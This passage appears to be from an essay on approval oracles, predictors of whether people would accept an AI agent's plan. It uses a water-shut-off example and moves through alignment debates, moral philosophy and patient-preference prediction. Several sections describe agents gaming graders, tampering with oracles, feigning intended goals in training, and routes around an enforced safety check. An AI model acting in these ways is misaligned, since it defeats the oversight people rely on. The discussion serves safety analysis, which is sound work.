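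Liang and colleagues attribute the improvement to keeping the simulation independent of what the chatbot told the customer. Exaggeration can raise the customer's hopes, but it can't change the simulated outcome, so the chatbot gains nothing from it. The water company could apply the same rule by giving the predictor the sensor data and the raw plan, but never the agent's account of them.

But the shop was a much easier case than a water supply. The outcome that mattered was whether a product met one known requirement, and a table of features contained the answer. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query may not capture the effects of longer, more complicated processes.

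A shut-off has thousands of effects, and a description of all of them would be as useless to residents as one that left out the benzene, so somebody or something has to choose which to include. The forecasts could help rank the effects if each effect's score is its probability multiplied by how much approval would fall if residents knew about it. The benzene scores 0.70 × (0.91 − 0.05) = 0.60. Rusty water for an hour might have a probability of 0.90 and lower approval by 0.04, which gives 0.036. The benzene therefore goes at the top of the description and the rust near the bottom. This method takes many more queries and can only rank effects that the predictor has listed. It could also miss effects that are harmless separately but serious together.

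The software should also tell residents the odds instead of averaging their reactions to each outcome. Suppose the chance of benzene is only 10%. Averaging gives 0.90 × 0.91 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.82, which is above the cut-off. But if the description mentioned a one in ten chance of benzene in the tap water, very few residents would approve. The odds have to be in terms that people understand, so "a small increase in the risk of leukaemia" is better than a concentration in micrograms, although it is easier to slant.

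A water company could test most of this before relying on it. It could add known hazards to the data for simulated repairs and count how often each appeared in the description. It could then show the descriptions to residents and compare their ratings with the forecasts. This would distinguish between failures to predict an effect, failures to mention it, and failures to predict how people would react. It would not reveal hazards that the test's designers don't know about either, such as the sealant.

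## Why an agent would follow the forecast

Even if the description mentions the benzene and the oracle correctly forecasts approval of 0.31, the agent must still choose to drop the plan. An agent that already wants what is good for the residents seems not to need a forecast of their approval, while one that wants something else has no reason to act on it, just as a burglar would not call off a break-in after learning that the owner disapproves.

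An agent might follow the forecast for at least three reasons. It might mean well but know little about people, it might have been given a motive to defer, which might be easier to instil than a full set of values, or the program around it might give it no choice. Each of these requires somebody to have already solved a different hard problem.

### An agent that means well but knows little

An engineer who has just moved from abroad to run a town's water supply may want to do right by the residents but not know that most of them will be cooking for a festival on Thursday night. The engineer would be glad to ask someone who knew. Similarly, a well-meaning agent may not know what people would approve of, and would be glad to have a forecast. It has no reason to leave the benzene out of a description, or to keep rewording a plan until the oracle predicts approval.

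But developers would first have to build an agent that cares about the residents, which most people in the field consider the hardest part of alignment. The oracle would then only improve the agent's judgment, by an amount that depended on how much more it knew than the agent. Today's agents usually run on language models that have learned from much the same text as an oracle would. If the agent wrongly considered 50 out of 1,000 plans acceptable, an oracle that had also learned from local polls might catch 40 of them, while one that had learned only from the same text as the agent might catch 5.

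An agent could still benefit from consulting an oracle that knows no more than it does. During a long repair, the agent may never consider the festival unless a step in its program makes it ask what residents would say.

### A motive to defer

The motive "go ahead only if the residents would approve" is much shorter to state than a list of everything the residents care about. If simple motives are easier to instil than complicated ones, developers might be able to instil this one first.

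Even some pessimists partly agree. In a 2023 debate about GPT-4, one of them guessed that making a very capable AI corrigible, meaning willing to let people correct it, would take far less information than making it behave like a trustworthy human. But they thought it would still take a lot, and that training an AI to be highly competent works against corrigibility.

For deference to work, developers must already be able to give an agent a motive of their choice, and that motive must last as the agent becomes more capable. They must also get the details right. Another participant in the debate distinguished several aims that an agent might learn from being graded by a model. For an approval oracle, they would be:

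- The agent wants high forecasts. It then has a reason to tamper with the oracle.
- The agent wants plans that the oracle would rate highly when working normally. It has no reason to tamper, but if it came across a phrase that made the oracle overrate harmful plans, it would use the phrase. The oracle would be working normally and would simply be wrong.
- The agent wants plans that are good for the residents. It would do neither of these things, but developers would have had to instil good values after all.

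A useful motive to defer probably lies between the last two. The agent would want the residents' own judgment of an honest description to settle whether it goes ahead. This motive is still short to describe, but the agent would need to understand well what makes a description honest, and to care about that too.

### A program that forces the consultation

The builder could instead have the surrounding software block any order to the valve that lacks a forecast above 0.80, so the agent doesn't have to value anyone's approval.

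One difficulty is that the agent needs a goal to come up with plans. With the check, that goal can be rougher, but the builder still has to supply it.

Here security must be solved beforehand. This is at least a familiar sort of problem, since people already keep burglars out without changing their motives. The agent must have no other way to close the valve, such as phoning the repair crew and telling it that the council has agreed. The check must cover every kind of action that could do harm, including sending emails, and the oracle must remain reliable on plans that the agent has selected because they pass.

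Requiring an agent to consult the oracle before it acts can only stop actions. Suppose the agent notices a dangerous crack in a pipe that is not part of its job. If nothing in its goal leads it to report the crack, it won't propose a report, and the oracle will have nothing to reject. The requirement therefore works best with an agent that already has fairly good motives, so it is useful alongside alignment but would replace it poorly.

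### Barnett's argument

The 2023 debate was about whether language models had made any of this easier. The researcher Matthew Barnett started it with *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, an essay addressed to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), as the Singularity Institute had renamed itself. The argument has four premises:

1. GPT-4 can tell us which outcomes are good and which are bad, almost as well as an average person can.
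2. Specifying human values means having an explicit function that does this.
3. A function about as good as ordinary human judgment is good enough.
4. Researchers at MIRI had said that such a function would be hard to obtain.

Barnett concluded that one important part of alignment was turning out to be easier than MIRI had expected.

The first premise requires an AI that both understands human values and reports them truthfully, because people couldn't use the knowledge of an AI that lied or said nothing. Barnett's point was that people can ask GPT-4 a question and read the answer. He expected that they could soon use a successor as an adequate "human value function". An approval oracle is close to what he had in mind, although it forecasts people's verdicts instead of giving its own.

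Barnett supported the third premise with a story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. In the story, you ask a genie to get your mother out of a burning building, and it throws her out, killing her, because your wish left out almost everything you cared about. Barnett takes the missing part to be the judgments you would make yourself. If so, the genie needs only an ordinary person's values, since an ordinary person would never try to save someone's mother that way.

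For the fourth premise, Barnett cites Nate Soares, also of MIRI, who wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a talk the following year, Soares described a scene from the Disney film Fantasia in which Mickey Mouse orders an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called this a fairly realistic picture of AI. Barnett didn't expect near-future systems to fail like the broom.

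Barnett also conceded, "I'm not arguing that GPT-4 actually cares about maximizing human value." Developers with a good value function would still have to get a machine to pursue it.

When asked for a concrete plan, Barnett cautiously endorsed using such a model to grade an agent during training. He gave the general strategy a better than even chance of working to his satisfaction for AI of roughly human ability, if someone found a way to make the agent adopt the intended objective. His questioner replied that this sounded like basically the whole alignment problem. That seems right, at least for the dilemma about oracles, because if Barnett's premises are true, builders nearly have a good oracle but still lack an agent motivated to use it.

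### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky replied that since 1996 he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting "what a human will thumbs-up or thumbs-down". He said the hard part was getting it to prefer what people prefer. The genie story matters because human wishes are complicated, so developers have to give the AI complicated preferences using methods that are unreliable even for simple ones.

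Yudkowsky accepted that an AI has to be able to represent human values before it can prefer them. But he compared progress on prediction to making smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. The bearings might be part of the machine if anyone could build it, but better bearings shouldn't make anyone much more hopeful. He also admitted that MIRI hadn't foreseen GPT-4, so it hadn't worded its earlier explanations with such a model in mind.

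Barnett answered, correctly, that he had never accused MIRI of expecting AI to misunderstand people, and that he had said so in the essay. His claim was about a function that people can use, which is different from knowledge somewhere inside a machine. Yudkowsky's reply is better read as an argument that Barnett's conclusion matters little even if true. The comparison with perpetual motion is also unfair, because physics rules that out, while nobody has proved that developers can't instil a preference.

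A defender of MIRI argued that preferences should be harder to instil than accurate beliefs because reality "bites back" against false beliefs but not against bad preferences. If the water agent is wrong about how pipes behave, the street floods, and training can correct the error. But suppose the agent cares only about calculating digits of pi, and has worked out that pleasing its developers will get it more computing time. It will repair valves just as well as an agent that cares about the residents, so training that rewards good repairs can't favour one over the other.

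Another participant objected that developers choose what training penalizes. If half of the examples are about good conduct, training penalizes bad conduct as much as false beliefs. This is a good answer to the worry that training neglects conduct, but it doesn't rule out the agent that likes pi, which behaves perfectly for as long as it needs its developers' help. The objector's stronger point was that training reinforces particular behaviours, and that there is no obvious reason for this to produce such a strange agent instead of a decent one.

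How likely it is may depend on how simple the possible goals are. One participant argued that what matters is how hard a goal is to specify compared with its rivals, given everything the AI already knows. Suppose that training favours simple goals so strongly that each additional bit halves a goal's chances:

P(goal) ∝ 2^(−bits)

If caring about the residents takes 40 bits to specify and a rival goal that does equally well in training takes 30, the rival is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely. If a better model understands the world so well that each goal takes 10 fewer bits, the rival is still 1,024 times as likely. The numbers are invented, but they show how an AI could understand human values much better without becoming any more likely to adopt them.

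The same participant was more hopeful about oracles, because prediction might be a relatively simple goal, simpler than human values. If so, it would be easier to train a model that only predicts approval than an agent that cares about it. The participant thought it unclear whether prediction is also simpler than the goals of a system that merely pretends to have the intended goal during training.

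Yudkowsky had a separate objection to putting a language model's moral judgments in charge of a superintelligence. Such a model has learned how people on the internet talk about morality, and he thought no sane plan would give it control of the galaxy. He would rather instil concepts such as corrigibility and having a low impact on the world, which he said are missing from the training text because people don't have those values. Somebody replied that people write about these ideas, so a model could learn them.

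Yudkowsky's objection is a strong argument against making predicted approval an agent's target, particularly because agents can exploit a grader, but it is a much weaker argument against using predicted approval as a veto. A model of how people talk about morality may be terrible for setting an agent's goals and still correctly predict that residents don't want benzene in their water.

### Calling GPT and dialling a stranger

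In one participant's summary of the debate, Yudkowsky's side says that human values are a small target, which an AI is unlikely to hit by chance. Barnett's side answers that these values can now be specified in one line of code: "and now call GPT and ask it what's good". Barnett called the summary reasonably accurate, especially about his own part in the discussion.

Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, replied that a program could just as well dial a random phone number and ask whoever answered. That instruction is short too. Even a particular ten-digit number takes only about 34 bits to specify, but nobody thinks telephones solved part of the alignment problem. Bensinger added that it wouldn't help to call a moral philosopher, or even Paul Christiano. People would need a specific way to use GPT-4 that makes alignment easier to be much more hopeful because of it.

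Several participants thought this was a bad comparison. One argued that phoning a human fails mainly because the human is less intelligent than the system asking for advice. Another said consulting an integrated language model was more like calling someone as smart as you who is plugged into your brain. A person on the phone doesn't know the background to your decision, couldn't take it all in, and is too slow to consult about everything. A language model built into the agent would share the agent's train of thought and knowledge of the situation, and would keep up with the agent.

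A third reply was that developers now build AI from parts that already contain concepts of what people want, so they might be able to point to those concepts directly. In the older picture, developers assemble a powerful reasoner from parts that have nothing to do with human values, and must specify its goals before it has learned what people want. The participant conceded that the problem was still hard, because nobody could read or steer the models well.

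These replies show that a language model is a much better adviser than a stranger on the telephone, but not that the agent will take its advice, which was the original question. Only the last reply suggests how the agent might come to do so. If developers could locate the concept of "what residents would accept" inside an agent, they might be able to build its motives around that concept.

Speed is the most useful of these advantages for an approval oracle, and a separate oracle has it too. Building the oracle into the agent's reasoning is riskier because the oracle would inherit the agent's mistakes about the pipe. If the agent had reasoned its way to a bad plan, the same reasoning would skew the forecast. Anthropic hid its agent's messages from the classifier for a similar reason. It is probably better to give the oracle the agent's data without its reasoning.

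A defender of MIRI also asked what use an AI that matches human moral judgment would be, when there are already plenty of humans. The same person suggested that it might make enormous numbers of judgments without anyone hiring thousands of people. That now looks like a practical benefit, given how many dangerous commands Anthropic's testers approved and its classifier blocked. But it solves the problem of tired reviewers, not the problem of an agent that doesn't care.

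One participant joked that the line of code might end up querying GPT about what Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, thinks is good. Whoever writes that line chooses whose judgment the agent follows, even if the agent defers perfectly.

### The alien actress

Zack Davis's *Alignment Implications of LLM Successes* (2023) presents the dispute as a dialogue between a pessimist, Doomimir, and an optimist, Simplicia. Simplicia points out that GPT-4, playing a helpful assistant, agrees to let people shut it down, and that connecting it to a command line could let it actually shut itself off. Doomimir replies that this is only roleplay, and that the model would claim to be a cat if asked.

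Doomimir compares the model to an alien whom people have captured and forced to act in a play. She learns her lines and performs as instructed, but the director can't infer from her character's obedience whether she plans to rebel after the show. Similarly, an agent that consults the oracle before every shut-off might do so because it respects the residents, or because developers punished it for failing to.

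Simplicia answers that the alien already had goals on arrival and learned her lines to avoid punishment, whereas a language model gets its behaviour from the training data. She mentions a small network that learned to add numbers as if on a clock with 59 hours, so that 50 plus 20 makes 11. The network was trained on 80% of the possible sums and could in principle have given any answers to the rest, but it got them right. She doesn't think the network has hidden goals and does arithmetic only while people watch.

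This example shows that training can produce what developers intended even where they gave no examples. But arithmetic is an unusually clean case, because the examples all had correct answers and a simple rule fits them. Examples of good conduct may fit "do what the residents would want" and "do what looks good to whoever is checking" equally well. This is much like the difficulty with the engineer who labels programs.

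The characters also disagree about what evolution suggests about AI. Natural selection favoured people who had more children, but it gave them a taste for sugar and sex instead of a desire for descendants, and they later invented ice cream and condoms. Doomimir expects AI to go wrong in the same way. Simplicia replies that people in cities still eat, make friends and tell stories, as their ancestors did, so the behaviour carried over well even though the desire for descendants never existed. This is encouraging for building an agent with a motive to defer, because the builder only needs the agent to keep its habit of consulting people in new situations, not to care about its training score.

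Simplicia also worries about obedience, and imagines a servant who enjoys taking orders and might use mind control to make her bossier. She expects obedience to break down somewhere between present systems and a superintelligence, and wants to know when. Doomimir thinks this is the wrong question. In his view, nobody should rely on limited hardware to contain an AI that would plot to kill people if it could think for long enough. He wants "unity of will", meaning an AI that is on your side all along.

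This objection is serious if a hostile agent is being forced to consult an oracle, but weaker if the oracle is a check on an agent that mostly shares its users' aims and only sometimes gets carried away. Simplicia answers that training on so much data about how humans do things is the way to get unity of will.

### What later models have shown

Both sides agree that language models know a lot about what people value, that knowing this is different from caring about it, and that an AI needs the knowledge before it can care. Their dispute over what MIRI said before 2023 matters to the people involved but barely affects whether anyone should build an approval oracle. A year later, Barnett wrote that he stood by the content of his essay but had worded it carelessly.

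Barnett and Soares still disagree about how good a value function has to be. Barnett thought that average human judgment would do, and offered to consider bets that models would soon match it. He would probably have won a bet about everyday behaviour in the United States, but a bet about other countries, or about questions that split people evenly, would have been much riskier. Soares denied that even very good answers to moral dilemmas could settle the matter, because the hard part is finding something that remains good when a very capable system pursues it. Whether something remains good in that case depends on how people's considered values differ from the verdicts they give.

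The other open question is what would count as evidence that a model cares. One participant asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 predicts human preferences without sharing them, since nobody can read its motives. Another accepted that existing models care about people's preferences in some sense, but doubted that they would keep caring under much stronger pressure. This participant would have been more optimistic if developers could make models that resist users' attempts to trick them into misbehaving, without filters around them. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both still put a separate checker between their coding agents and risky actions, so neither relies on the agent's motives alone.

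Some of the best evidence on the gap between knowing and acting comes from Anthropic's classifier, which caught most of the real cases in which an agent did more than the user wanted. A language model could therefore usually recognize such an action, even though an agent had just taken it. The agents may have cared what the user wanted but never considered, while busy with the task, whether an action went beyond that. In that case, requiring them to consult the oracle would solve much of the problem.

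A builder could test this by making the consultation optional. Suppose a water agent gets 1,000 simulated repairs, and asking the oracle delays each one by a few minutes. If the agent consults the oracle on 60% of the repairs whether or not residents would like the plan, it is probably skipping the rest just to save time. If it consults the oracle on 90% of the plans residents would like but only 30% of those they would hate, it is avoiding answers it can predict, which would be strong evidence that it knows what residents want and doesn't care. An agent that consulted the oracle every time would be harder to interpret, because it might have realised it was being tested.

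## Whether predicted approval can stand in for values

Suppose the descriptions are honest, the forecasts are accurate, and the agent drops every plan that residents would reject. The agent could still do wrong if people's approval is a poor guide to what it should do.

Using predicted approval in place of values may rest on any of three claims. The most modest is that approval is evidence of value, because people mostly approve of things that are good. A bolder claim is that approval makes things valuable, in which case there is no separate value for it to be evidence of. The third is that an agent is permitted to carry out a plan if the people affected would approve. None of these claims follows from the others. For example, a surgeon can be certain that an operation would be good for a patient and still have no right to perform it, and you can give a friend permission to paint your kitchen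 even if the new colour benefits nobody.

### A perfect forecast from a slave society

Imagine that engineers train an approval oracle only on text from a society that accepts slavery, and it predicts this society's approval perfectly. An agent that manages a port asks whether the citizens would approve of auctioning the captives aboard a newly arrived ship. The oracle returns 0.95, and 95% of the citizens would approve.

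Engineers can already build something roughly like this. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a 7.24-billion-parameter model trained on historical text so that its knowledge stops at 1913. *Time Machine Experiments* (Varnum et al., 2026) describes a larger model, Talkie, trained only on English text published before 1930. It also says that telling a modern model to answer as if it were living in the past does not reliably remove its knowledge of later events. The perfect accuracy is still hypothetical. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models represent the years from 1831 to 1930 and found none fully persuasive.

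If approval is evidence of value, its strength depends on how much more often people approve of good plans than of bad ones:

odds after the forecast = odds before × P(approve | good) / P(approve | bad)

Suppose residents would approve of 90% of the repair plans that are good for the town and 30% of those that are bad. The ratio of these rates is 3, so residents' approval raises the odds that a plan is good from even to 3 to 1. At the port, the citizens have grown up with slavery and many of them profit from it. If 95% would approve of the auction whether it was right or wrong, the ratio is 1, and their approval is no evidence that the auction is right. A more accurate oracle would not change this, because the ratio depends on what the citizens approve of.

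Asking more citizens would not help much either. If ten people took their opinion from the same newspaper, and each one's approval had a ratio of 3, their combined ratio would still be 3. It would be 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, only if they formed their opinions independently.

Approval is therefore better evidence when the people who give it have to live with the results. Residents who approve of a bad shut-off will have no water at home, while the citizens at the port lose nothing if they are wrong about the auction.

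### Reflection, wider data and dissent

The forecast of 0.95 is right about the citizens, so it needs no correction. The builder could instead change the query to ask about citizens who have reflected, people elsewhere, or those who objected.

Reflection sometimes corrects people's values, but it can be slow. John Newton, who wrote the hymn "Amazing Grace", had a religious conversion in 1748, captained slave ships for several years afterwards, and published an attack on the slave trade in 1788. In 1750, an oracle that accurately predicted what Newton would say about the trade after an afternoon's thought would probably have predicted approval. Reflection can also produce better excuses. Aristotle knew that some people considered slavery unjust, thought about it at length, and argued that some people were slaves by nature.

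Wider data would help only if it came from societies that disapproved of slavery. Slavery was common in much of the ancient world, so adding more ancient text might raise the predicted approval. Text from today would lower it, but nobody at the port could have had such text, just as we have none from the year 2200. If we are making a comparable mistake, perhaps in how we treat farm animals, an oracle trained on our writing will predict that we approve of it.

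A builder might try to extrapolate from trends in opinion. *Text-based inference of moral sentiment change* (2020) presents a method for inferring such trends from old texts, and traces sentiment towards slavery over two centuries. *ProgressGym* (2024) proposes "progress alignment", in which AI systems would account for moral change instead of locking in present-day values. Its historical models reflected real trends only to a limited degree. More accurate trends could also mislead. Many politicians in the American South once called slavery a necessary evil, but in 1837 Senator John Calhoun called it a positive good. Extrapolating from white Southern opinion over those decades would have pointed towards more slavery. *ProgressGym* deliberately makes no assumption about which direction is progress, so its approach can't by itself distinguish improvement from decline.

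The most promising correction is to consult dissenting voices, because some of the people who knew slavery best wrote about it. If the agent asks the same oracle whether the captives would approve of the auction, the forecast might be 0.01. An agent that acted on the lowest forecast for any group would then stop the sale, but a society that sells people is unlikely to list the captives among the groups to be considered. Drexler's advice to stop and ask when approval is in doubt has the same weakness, since the agent would ask the citizens.

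The written record also contains too little from the people who suffered. *What Do Historical Language Models Model?* argues that historical models reflect surviving archives rather than the populations of the past, and that those archives depend on who could write and what others preserved. Several Southern states, for example, made it a crime to teach enslaved people to read. Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* says Talkie's personas closely match the well-off people who published in the nineteenth century, such as physicians, journalists and gentlemen.

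Even with a complete record, the agent would have to decide which dissenters were right. Nineteenth-century Britain had campaigners against slavery and campaigners against smallpox vaccination, and both groups were once small and unpopular. To judge which group was right, the agent would have to examine their arguments. The oracle can help by finding the objections and predicting who would be persuaded by them, but the number of supporters doesn't determine whether an objection is sound.

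Using the oracle could make such a mistake last longer. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) calls this value lock-in, and warns that a model trained at one moment may make that moment's norms harder to change. In 1835, postmasters in the American South refused to deliver abolitionist pamphlets. An agent that ran the mail and relied on an oracle to predict white Southerners' approval would have refused too, and the next oracle would have learned from a record with fewer objections to slavery. The 2021 paper recommends retraining on new text, but this works only if people can still write and circulate that text. Builders should therefore not let an agent use predicted approval to decide whether to restrict petitions, newspapers or protests, however unpopular they are.

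### Good because they approve, or approved because it is good

Some philosophers who hold that approval is what makes things valuable would still agree that the citizens' approval is worthless, because they would consider the citizens the wrong judges.

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Euthyphro tells Socrates that the pious is whatever all the gods love. Socrates asks whether the gods love it because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. The same question applies to the overnight shut-off. If residents would approve of the plan because it is good, then something else makes it good, and their approval is at best a sign that it is good. If the plan is good because they would approve, then their approval cannot be mistaken. The second answer seems to make the auction good as well, at least at the port.

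The usual response is to idealise the judge. In a 1952 paper, Roderick Firth described an ideal observer who knows every non-moral fact and can vividly imagine all of them at once, including what an act is like for everyone it affects. The observer has no personal stake or attachment, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal human being. Firth proposed that an act is right if any such observer would react to it with a certain kind of approval. Such an observer would feel what it is like to stand on the auction block and would have no money in the sale, so disapproval seems very likely.

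Peter Railton argued in 1986 that what is good for a person is what they would want their actual self to want if they were fully and vividly informed and made no errors of reasoning. In Railton's example, a dehydrated traveller named Lonnie has an upset stomach and craves milk, which would make things worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids, so clear fluids are good for Lonnie. Railton then extended the account to what is morally right by considering what would be rational from a point of view that counts everyone's interests equally.

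In 1989, David Lewis defined a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions, meaning the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it. For Lewis, valuing something means desiring to desire it, so a smoker who craves cigarettes but wishes the craving would stop does not value smoking. Lewis accepted that people might respond differently even under ideal conditions, in which case something could be a value for some people and not for others.

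Each account changes a different part of the query, F = E[R | H, d(a), c]:

| What makes the shut-off good | What the oracle would have to predict |
|---|---|
| Residents' actual approval | How residents would rate the description |
| Firth's ideal observer | How an impartial person who knew and vividly imagined every effect would react |
| Railton's informed advisers | What each resident, fully informed, would want for their actual self, followed by a way to weigh the answers equally |
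| Lewis's dispositions | What residents would desire to desire once they had fully imagined a night with and without water |

Nobody could check a forecast for the accounts in the lower three rows, just as nobody could check a forecast of approval after a thousand years of reflection. If any of those three accounts is correct, even a perfect forecast of actual approval is only evidence of value, which is the weaker claim.

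Fully informed judges may also be impossible. David Sobel argued in 1994 that some ways of life can be understood only by living them, and that living one can make it impossible to appreciate another. Someone who has tried many kinds of life cannot know what it is like to be an Amish person who has never heard of the alternatives. If the judge instead forgot each life before starting the next and remembered them all at the end, the memories would come from different points of view, and there would be no obvious reason to trust the judge's reaction to them. Sobel added that a vastly improved self might see our actual lives as we would see life after severe brain damage, and conclude that we would be better off dead.

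Connie Rosati objected in 1995 that so much information would turn someone into a different sort of person. A resident could reasonably ask why that different person's wishes should settle what is good for them. Having once been the resident is not a good enough reason, because the same would be true of someone the resident became through brainwashing.

These are strong objections to asking which entire life would be best, but they matter much less for a decision about a shut-off. A resident can learn about the benzene without becoming a different person or living as anyone else, and would readily accept that their informed opinion was better than their earlier one. Small improvements in information are therefore worth simulating even if the idea of a perfectly informed judge makes no sense.

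Idealising the judge also brings back Socrates' question. Firth's observer is impartial and well informed, but someone could also define an observer who is loyal to slaveholders. If impartiality is the right quality because impartial people see more clearly what is good, then what is good does not depend on the observer's approval. Otherwise, the choice of observer looks arbitrary. A defender can answer that impartiality is part of what we mean by moral judgment. That may be true, but whoever builds the oracle still has to put some moral content into the query.

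### What people say and what they would come to say

The same division appeared in the 2023 debate over Barnett's argument about GPT-4, where one participant thought that the two sides often meant different things by "human values". The term can mean what you learn by asking people what they value and what they would do in various situations, or what people would endorse after a long process of learning and argument. Yudkowsky had called a version of the second meaning "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown closer together.

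An approval oracle can supply values in the first sense. The participant thought that working out values in the second sense would take new moral ideas and arguments, and would be about as hard as scientific discovery. At the port, the first sense gives 0.95, while the second might give anything from 0 upwards, depending on what the citizens concluded from their arguments.

Barnett accepted that a complete account of human values would require extrapolation. He replied that an AI with a limited task needs much less, and that MIRI had itself once recommended starting with limited tasks. An agent can repair valves without poisoning anybody, for example, without knowing what humanity would ultimately want for the future of civilisation. This is a good defence of using the oracle for ordinary work, but it gets weaker as the agent's decisions become larger and harder to reverse.

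Critics of extrapolation doubt that it has a single result. A person's mood when they first hear an argument may affect whether they accept it, and accepting it affects how they hear the next one. Someone who reads Aristotle before a slave's autobiography might end up with different values from someone who reads them in the opposite order. There is also no standard way to make a person wiser, so the designer of the process has to choose which changes count as improvements.

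Defenders reply that an AI could act where the extrapolated wishes agree and leave everything else alone. One of them imagined a thousand copies of a thoughtful researcher living together and discussing what the AI should do, with the AI acting only when a large majority agreed. Slightly different versions of the group might reach different decisions, but the defender would be happy with a version chosen at random. Another suggestion was to extrapolate only moderately, since the first steps may point in a fairly stable direction even if the process has no endpoint.

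A builder could use a modest version of this by having the oracle simulate residents discussing a plan 100 times, with the arguments in a different order each time. If the plan wins approval in 97 of the discussions, the order hardly matters. If it wins in 55, the result depends more on the order than on what the residents believe, and the agent should take the plan to real people. Agreement in all 100 would still not prove that the plan was good, because every discussion uses the same simulated residents and the same model.

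### How Scientist AI records moral statements

Bengio and colleagues do not promise that Scientist AI, their predictor that separates facts from claims, can determine directly whether an act like the auction is wrong. They record moral statements, like other claims, as things people have said, so "torture is wrong" becomes "Agent A said 'torture is wrong'". They treat "Red is the best color" the same way, because it looks like a statement of fact but expresses a preference.

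This lets Bengio and colleagues stay neutral on whether moral statements can be true or false. Some philosophers hold that they can, and others that they express attitudes and are neither. Both groups agree that the claim "Agent A said the words" is true or false. Bengio and colleagues therefore limit their argument for accuracy to claims with a definite truth value. They write that if moral claims do have one, the system has "no guarantee of convergence to the moral truth", and that human scientists don't either.

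But the Predictor must also treat the truth of each claim as one possible reason someone made it, so it would have to assign some probability to the claim that slavery is permissible.

The port's records might contain thousands of statements that slavery is permissible. One explanation is that slavery is permissible. Another is that the speakers made money from it, which would fit better if merchants with more money in the trade defended it more often. The Predictor could then discount the statements heavily, in effect inferring that the ratio of P(approve | good) to P(approve | bad) was close to 1. This is an advantage over an approval oracle, which would only repeat the 0.95.

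However, discounting the citizens' opinion does not establish that slavery is wrong. When a laboratory test detects benzene, the presence of benzene explains the result. Gilbert Harman argued in 1977 that an act's wrongness does not explain in the same way why someone judges it to be wrong, because their upbringing and psychology are enough to explain the judgment. Nicholas Sturgeon replied that moral facts do explain things, and that the evil of slavery helps explain why people organised against it. If Sturgeon is right, the history of revolts and petitions is evidence the Predictor could learn from. If Harman is right, the probability it gives to "slavery is wrong" will depend mostly on the prior its designers chose. Either way, it seems unwise to let that probability determine what an agent does.

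### Predicting what a patient would choose

An agent might not need to know what is good if the people affected would permit what it does. Doctors have long had to work out what unconscious patients would permit. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes a 26-year-old woman who suffers a cardiac arrest and severe brain damage. Six months later she is in a vegetative state and depends on a feeding tube. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about what she would have wanted.

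The usual standard in such cases is substituted judgment, under which a relative or other surrogate tries to make the choice the patient would have made. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates this into a factual question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that doctors ought to act on the answer. A predictor can help only with the factual question.

Relatives are not very good at predicting what treatment a patient would want. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) drew on 16 studies in which patients said what they would want in hypothetical situations and surrogates tried to predict their answers. The surrogates were right about 68% of the time. They did no better if the patient had chosen them or had discussed treatment with them beforehand.

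Shalowitz and colleagues then tried a simple rule based on what most Americans say they want. It predicts that a patient will want life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and will not want it otherwise. The rule uses no information about the patient beyond this chance. On the scenarios where they could compare the two, which were easier than average, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the family surrogates 78.4%.

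*Treatment Decision Making for Incapacitated Patients* (Rid and Wendler, 2014) proposes building a better predictor by surveying a representative sample of people about 10 to 20 situations and relating their answers to characteristics such as age, religion and experience of illness. Critics objected that a patient deserves more than the average opinion of similar people. Earp and colleagues therefore proposed training a language model on the patient's own emails, medical records and other writing, as a kind of "digital psychological twin".

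The first working predictor based on machine learning is closer to the 2014 design. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used data on 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. The best accuracy was 70.6%, and all three versions of the model did better than the participants' partners. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026), supporters of the personal version cite a study of attitudes and preferences, though not of medical choices, in which a model given interviews was about 85% accurate.

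A single accuracy figure also treats both kinds of mistake as equal. Let p be the probability that a patient wants resuscitation, and suppose that letting someone die who wanted to live is ten times as bad as reviving someone who did not. Doctors should then resuscitate whenever

p × 10 > (1 − p) × 1

which means whenever p is above 1/11, or about 0.09. A predictor that reports only the likelier answer would recommend withholding treatment from a patient with a 40% chance of wanting it. The water agent's builder likewise needs the probability, and has to decide how bad each mistake would be. That decision is a value judgment, and the forecast does not contain it.

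Nobody can fully check these predictions, because many of the patients never recover and those who do may have changed their minds. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences about end-of-life care in unpredictable ways. Earp and colleagues (2026) would test predictors on healthy people who answer hypothetical questions, and compare the predictors with surrogates facing the same difficulty. This seems reasonable, since the usual alternative is a relative's prediction, which is also uncertain.

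### A forecast of consent is not consent

Starke and Jox (2024), in *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots*, object that even a perfectly accurate predictor would not respect a patient's autonomy. A decision could match the patient's wishes by chance, so respect must depend partly on how people reach the decision. They think respecting autonomy requires someone who understands the patient's reasons and can take responsibility. They also doubt that relatives would remain in charge, because few would feel able to overrule a predictor that had a better record than families.

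Earp and colleagues answer that relatives often don't know the patient's reasons either, and that it is useful to know whether a grandfather would want treatment, even without knowing why. This is convincing for unconscious patients. If nobody can ask the patient, demanding real consent rules out every option, including doing nothing.

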